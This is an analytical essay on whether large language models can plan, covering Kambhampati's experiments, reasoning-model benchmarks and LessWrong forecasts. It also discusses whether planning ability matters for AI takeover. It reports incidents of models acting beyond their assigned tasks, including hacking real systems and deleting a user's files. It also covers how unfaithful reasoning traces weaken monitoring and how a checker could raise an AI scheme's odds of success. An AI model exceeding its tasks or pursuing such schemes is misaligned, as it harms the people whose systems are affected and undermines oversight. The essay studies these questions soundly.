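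### Did o1 refute the 2024 claim?

The case that o1-preview planned rests on Kambhampati's own test. His group had argued that near-zero scores on Mystery Blocksworld were evidence that earlier models were retrieving rather than planning. o1-preview then solved more than half of those problems, and over a third of a version that nobody had seen before. If failure on this test was evidence against planning, success has to be evidence for it. The model also had no verifier or planner to call on while it answered.

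Kambhampati replies that o1 is a different kind of system, and his group's two papers on it call it an "approximate reasoner" and fundamentally different from earlier LLMs. The 2024 claim was about models that learn from text and produce the most likely continuation, and the best of those still scored under 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, with or without an example. On this view, o1's success even supports the 2024 argument, because if o1 learned from answers that something else had checked, its makers had moved the checking from when the model is used to when it is trained. The model still did not guarantee correct plans, and it confidently produced 54 plans for impossible problems.

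Much of this is fair, and the weaker claim, that nothing inside an LLM guarantees a correct plan, still holds. The stronger claim fails because the position paper applied "can't" to any LLM that generates text piece by piece without outside help, and R1 answers questions that way. Kambhampati's group later dropped the sharp distinction between LLMs and reasoning models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models as transformer-based LLMs with further training. The 2024 experiments therefore showed a limit of one way of training LLMs, which Kambhampati mistook for a limit of LLMs in general.

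### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

By 2025 Kambhampati had accepted that reasoning models plan better, and was asking why. In the essay *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025), he, Stechly and Valmeekam separate two sources of improvement. One is extra computation when the model answers a question, such as generating many answers and selecting one. The other is extra training on attempts whose answers a verifier has accepted, which they describe as compiling the verifier's signal into the model.

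R1 produces pages of intermediate text full of "hmm", "wait" and "aha", and DeepSeek treated the "aha" as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues argue, controversially, that this text need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training rewards only the answer, so nothing forces the text to be a correct derivation or even relevant.

This is hard to test on R1, because nobody can mark pages of rambling English by program. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. For each of 500,000 training mazes, the model saw the maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* had solved it, and the path. A* explores the most promising square first, ranking each square n by

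f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the distance already travelled and h(n) an estimate of the distance left. Its record is a list of squares opened and closed, so a program can check every line of an imitation.

The researchers then trained a second model on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the reasoning record from a different maze. The reasoning therefore had the right form but was unrelated to the problem.

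| Training data | Correct paths, familiar kind of maze | Correct paths that followed a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The model with irrelevant records did slightly better. The gap was much larger in a second pair of models, trained on mazes with loops and tested on cave-like ones, where the model with correct records scored 62.1% and the one with irrelevant records scored 95.4%. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the scores but did not improve the reasoning. In the loop-trained model with correct records, accuracy on ordinary mazes rose from 41% to 64%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 89% to 52%.

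So a model can write nonsense and then give the right answer, and writing the nonsense helps it a great deal, though it is unclear why. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from a consistent pattern, because mixing correct and irrelevant records gave worse results than using either kind alone. Longer output also gives a model more computation before it answers, which would fit the time argument from the first interview.

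The experiment tested small models on one puzzle, so it should not be read as a finding about R1 or its successors. Even here, the first model's records were nearly always valid on familiar mazes. But the experiment does show that a right answer does not guarantee sound written reasoning, and it is riskier still to infer a right answer from sound written reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 2026 study by their group in which people who saw the intermediate text, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept wrong answers. They conclude that trust should come from checking the answer, and that safety monitoring should not depend on the text. Other researchers want developers to keep the text readable so that people can monitor it. Kambhampati and colleagues take the need for such appeals as a sign that the connection between the text and the answer is fragile.

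### Language models against conventional planners

Progress on planning continued. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared LLMs with Fast Downward. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode were the best of the LLMs. They did well on blocks and elevators but struggled in two of the five domains.

That November, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reported a much harder test, with results for newer models added in 2026. The test used 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems need at most 16 moves, while some in this test had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 moves. The LLMs worked without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem.

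| Problems solved out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu with ordinary names and three fewer with random strings, so it is accurate to call it a rival. The gaps were larger in some individual domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 30, but only 16 in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 31.

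One might suspect that Gemini saw through the disguise. Its intermediate text often identified four of the domains despite the random strings, Blocksworld and Sokoban among them, and never the other four. Corrêa and colleagues accept that familiarity may have helped in the first group. Their figures suggest it did not help much, since renaming cost Gemini 3.1 Pro seven problems in each group. (Kambhampati would object to this use of the text. His group also maintains that Google shows users only a summary of it.)

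These results settle most of the argument about LLMs' planning ability. GPT-4's score had fallen to almost nothing when the names changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 94% of its score after the same kind of change, on far larger problems. Remembering texts about blocks cannot explain that. The argument about guarantees is unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the ordinary problems, and Corrêa and colleagues could discard its invalid plans only because VAL identified them. The LLMs also used orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. The test accepted any valid plan, and conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest one.

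### Knowing what cannot be reached, and acting

Recognising impossible goals has improved less, at least in smaller models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* is a 2026 study of open models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Its statistical analysis separates two abilities. One is checking single actions, such as whether an action is legal now and what it changes. The other is judging what the whole problem allows: whether a state can ever be reached, and which facts every successful plan must make true on the way. The model that fits the answers best multiplies the two:

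P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ is the LLM's level of each ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1. If the first factor is 0.95 and the second is 0.2, the LLM succeeds 19% of the time, and raising the first to 1 would add only one percentage point. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. It is not yet known whether this holds for the largest models.

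Acting step by step adds a further difficulty. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. In one condition the model wrote a complete plan, and in the other it acted step by step through tools. It could inspect the current state at any time in the second condition, but a single illegal action ended the attempt. The second condition should never be harder, because an agent can fetch the task description, write the whole plan and then carry it out. Yet the best result on the solvable tasks fell from 78% to 40%. The agents mostly acted without checking the state, and illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. The agents recognised fewer than one in ten of the impossible tasks.

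The four models include Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and by then old, so the scores don't reliably indicate what the best agents of 2026 can do. The gap between the two conditions shows that a model's score on written plans can overstate how well it will act. Adding an LLM critic or a memory of past failures to the agent did not close the gap. Kambhampati and colleagues make a related distinction between an agent's intermediate text, which doesn't have to make sense to anyone else, and its calls to outside tools, which commit it to something and may be irreversible. They extend LLM-Modulo to check such calls while the agent is still working.

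### Proofs checked in Lean

In mathematics, one system can combine strong reasoning with an external verifier. In July 2024, four days before Scarfe's first interview with Kambhampati came out, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and it was trained by reinforcement learning on proofs that Lean had accepted. The problems were new, so AlphaProof could not have solved them just by retrieving stored proofs.

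Lean serves as what Kambhampati called a hard critic. It accepts a proof only if each step follows. Because it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started work.

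## Scarfe's doubts about AI catastrophe and the argument from planning

Scarfe had expressed doubts about AI catastrophe roughly a year before he first interviewed Kambhampati. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a debate in Toronto on whether AI poses an existential threat, meaning that it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Scarfe then discussed the debate on his podcast with David Foster, who has written a book on generative deep learning.

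According to the show notes from MLST, the two found the case for existential risk largely speculative. Tegmark claimed that AI has an unparalleled "blast radius", but they objected that he gave no credible account of how extinction would happen. Bengio suggested that machines would come to want to preserve themselves, but the two saw no evidence of such desires in current systems. They agreed most with Mitchell, who wanted the discussion to be based on data about existing AI. But they also criticised LeCun for not explaining in detail what current systems lacked or why nobody should fear superintelligence soon. Scarfe complained that without those details the debate turned into philosophy.

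The notes list a body, emotions and common sense among the things AI still lacked, but not planning. But Kambhampati's experiments tested what existing models could not do, which was the kind of evidence Scarfe had found missing from LeCun's case. The July 2024 interview may therefore have strengthened doubts he already had.

Nothing on record shows that the interview strengthened Scarfe's doubts about AI catastrophe. Its chapters and reading list contain nothing on existential risk, and the podcast's later episode notes do not connect Kambhampati's work with Scarfe's opinion of that risk.

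The podcast has kept returning to the subject. Machine Learning Street Talk's *How seriously should we take AI X-risk?*, the episode just before Kambhampati's in the same conference series, was an interview with Sayash Kapoor, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI. The episode notes include a good objection to Scarfe and Foster's demand for evidence: by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk exists, it may be too late to act. They also include the reply that governments have to prioritise and do not prepare for alien invasions. The episode's reading list includes an article whose title describes probabilities of AI catastrophe as too unreliable to inform policy.

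Since early 2025, guests on Machine Learning Street Talk have included Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who warn that uncontrolled AI development could cause extinction, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted human-level AI by 2028. When Brad Carson, a former Pentagon official who now campaigns on AI policy, appeared in 2026, Keith Duggar spent about eighty minutes pushing back. The choice of guests doesn't show what Scarfe himself thinks. In these notes he calls Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates virtual worlds, the most mind-blowing technology he has ever seen, but he gives no opinion on catastrophe.

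### Kambhampati on existential risk

Kambhampati has been more explicit, though mostly before LLMs became central to the argument. In 2017, when he was president of the AAAI, Arizona State University interviewed him for *Potential world-changing impacts of artificial intelligence raise promising possibilities and societal challenges*. Asked what AI meant for society, he brought up the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and said he did not share their pessimism. He added that AI would be a very powerful technology and that researchers should stay vigilant and work to limit unintended consequences.

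He was blunter on the podcast Voices in AI during the same presidency. He called talk of superintelligence and robots taking over "a huge distraction" from the effects AI was already having. He saw no technical basis for the fearmongering, though he accepted that a few people should be thinking about it. The AAAI had polled its elected fellows on when human-level AI might arrive, and the median answer was about 50 to 75 years.

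That argument depends on how far AI still has to go, not on anything machines can never do. When the host pressed him on creativity, Kambhampati said he knew of no theoretical reason why machines could not manage it, and only expected it to take longer than other things.

He later told Analytics India Magazine that the world needs no global AI policy, just as it has no global electricity policy, and that countries should be free to experiment. In the same conversation he said that LLMs can guess but cannot verify, though he did not offer this as a reason for his view on policy. His comparison of LLM agents with a gun left near a toddler shows that he takes accidents seriously, whatever his view of AI takeover.

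### The argument in premises

It is easy to see how someone might get from Kambhampati's results to Scarfe's doubts:

1. To take over, an AI would have to plan competently over a long period.
2. LLMs cannot plan.
3. So making LLMs larger will not produce an AI that could take over.

Neither Scarfe nor Kambhampati is on record making this argument, but others have made similar ones. Learning Library's *Calming the AI Doom Narrative* summarises a video whose maker argues that current LLMs carry out short, well-defined tasks assigned by people, and lack the long-range planning and agency that an existential threat would require. On the other side, Shapira presumably thought the interview was relevant to the question of extinction, since he spent three hours on it on a podcast about doom.

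*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, connects planning ability to AI catastrophe. It remarks that it is hard to imagine an AI carrying out a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting with the other copies of itself that are in on the plot. But the post's conclusion is about timing. If LLMs cannot reason in general, and neither size nor added tools fix this, then dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away, and a breakthrough may take one year or thirty.

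Two commenters on the post saw a further gap in the argument, because its conclusion is only about LLMs and so offers little reassurance about AI in general. One speculated that if LLMs lack some essential ingredient, a smaller system that has it might compete with them, so powerful AI could arrive sooner than the growth of LLMs would suggest. The other speculated that the most likely route to a dangerous system was for LLMs to become good enough to search for better designs, and for one of those designs to be dangerous.

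### Does a catastrophe need a planner?

The first premise is more plausible than the second. Anyone who wants to take power from governments and companies has to acquire resources, avoid discovery and anticipate what the other side will do. People who worry about AI takeover mostly agree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written some of the most careful versions of the case for worrying, lists planning, advanced capability and awareness of its strategic position among the properties that would make an AI system dangerous.

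However, the planner could be a person. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes the fear that AI will go rogue and the separate fear that criminals will use it, for instance to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. In the second case, the AI only has to supply knowledge that its user lacks. An LLM that failed every problem in PlanBench could still do that, so the first premise holds for takeover by an AI but not for every catastrophe involving one.

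Smaller harms need even less planning. Veiga reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks, in some cases by hacking into real systems. These incidents show that an agent can do damage without a long-range plan, but they do not refute the first premise. Breaking into a company's computers takes several steps, but it is a much smaller feat than overpowering everyone who might object.

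The computer scientist Cal Newport went further and argued on his podcast that such behaviour is itself a planning failure. He was responding to a newspaper report that more and more chatbots were ignoring human instructions. He said that an LLM asked for a plan writes a story that resembles one, without evaluating the steps or checking them against restrictions. If the story includes deleting someone's files, he argued, there was no malice in it. He concluded that LLMs should not produce plans for autonomous action on their own, which is also Kambhampati's advice.

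If Newport is right, the incidents are accidents, and we can learn little from them about an AI that seeks power. That is a fair reading of some of them. But his account of how LLMs write plans fits the models of 2023 much better than the reasoning models that now rival conventional planners. It is also a poor reason to worry less, because bad planners with access to real systems can still do harm, as the one that harmed the owner of the files did, even though this is a different danger from the one in the first premise.

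### Can the second premise survive better models?

"LLMs cannot plan" supports the conclusion only if it also applies to larger and later LLMs. Kambhampati's weaker claim, that LLMs can't guarantee their plans are correct, isn't enough, because some human conspirators have succeeded without such a guarantee. Reasoning models have refuted the stronger claim for formal planning problems.

It had a weakness even in 2024. Kambhampati's own proposal was that an LLM joined to a verifier can plan well, and a dangerous system could be a combination of that kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scheme has 100 steps, that an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and that any uncorrected mistake ruins the whole thing. Its chance of success is

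0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Now add a checker that catches nine mistakes in ten before they do any harm, and let the AI repair every mistake the checker catches. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of success becomes

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The LLM is no better than before. What has changed is the system around it.

The sceptic can reasonably reply that LLM-Modulo needs a checker, and no program can check whether a general will take a bribe or whether a bank will notice a transfer. A takeover would consist largely of steps like these, and many could not be tried twice. LLM-Modulo would therefore be much less useful for planning a takeover than for planning a trip. The reply is weaker for computer crime, where an agent can usually find out at once whether a password works or a program runs.

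Sceptics can also point to the difference between tidy and untidy problems. In a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin (2026) lists models' trouble with complex, real-world tasks among the key remaining gaps. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" in which models organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin considers the nature of this gap one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

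Years earlier, on Voices in AI, Kambhampati gave a reason to expect such gaps. When a person does one thing well, we assume they can do related things too, because that has usually been true of the people we've known. We have no such experience with machines. An image classifier that can tell thousands of categories apart may call a school bus an ostrich after a change to the image too small for anyone to see. So a model that can restack 477 blocks may still be unable to run a café, and it would be rash to infer from its success with blocks that it could carry out a coup. Inferences from failure need the same caution. If a machine's abilities aren't grouped the way we expect, a model that runs a café badly may still be very good at something more dangerous.

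### The LessWrong forecasts before and after o1

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is a useful case because its author took the planning results seriously, put numbers on the question, and later revised them publicly. It responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued that AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027 if existing trends continued. The author looked for the best evidence that they would not, and chose three kinds of task: Blocksworld, especially with the names disguised; scheduling trips and meetings; and ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples.

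A commenter discredited the scheduling evidence almost immediately by finding many errors in the paper behind it, including a meeting problem that seemed to have no solution. Then o1-preview solved most of the disguised block problems and scored 21.2% on ARC's public test, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (November 2024), a follow-up by the same author, gave new probabilities. The "prize mark" in the table is a score of 85% on ARC.

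| Forecast | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving on block problems and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| LLMs alone reach the prize mark before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with a program that runs its code in a loop, can reach it | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that, with the same help, can reach it | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves enough to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

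The 100% is generous because the forecast was about improvement with scale, and o1-preview may not have been any larger than earlier models. The author concedes in a footnote that o1-preview's extra computation makes the comparison uneven, but thinks this matters little if the question is whether LLMs can reason at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary LLM, had also reached 21% on ARC, so the forecast had some support apart from o1.

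The last row matters most for risk, because AI that does AI research could speed up everything else. A rise from 65% to 80% takes the odds from about 1.9 to 1 up to 4 to 1. In other words, the author treated the new results as roughly twice as likely in a world where the current architecture gets that far as in a world where it doesn't. That is a moderate revision, and a reasonable one for evidence from small puzzles. (The author also thought the forecast too vague to bet on and invited readers to disregard it.)

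In June 2024, before the estimate changed, the planning failures were fresh and had no good answer, yet this author still thought the existing architecture would more likely than not get as far as original AI research. One commenter agreed that the failures should lengthen expected timelines, but not by enough to ignore the possibility of very short ones. Neither found Kambhampati's results reassuring, even when those results were at their strongest.

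A commenter on *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* objected to the revision, arguing that success on toy problems does not show that LLMs can scale to human-level AI. The commenter noted that people built the environment in which LLMs operate, including the language they reason in and the software that turns their words into actions, and argued that much of the difficulty may lie there. The post's author asked for specific tasks that LLMs would never manage, since earlier predictions of that kind had repeatedly failed.

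A later note, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, treats the question as answered and sees no fundamental limit in the architecture that would stop LLMs from reaching human-level AI. It gives an 85% probability that they will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% probability that they will do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as most people can. Both estimates assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power, so they are not directly comparable with the 80% from November 2024. They are also forecasts of ability. An AI that could plan a takeover would still need a reason or an order to attempt one, and planning tests don't measure how likely that is.
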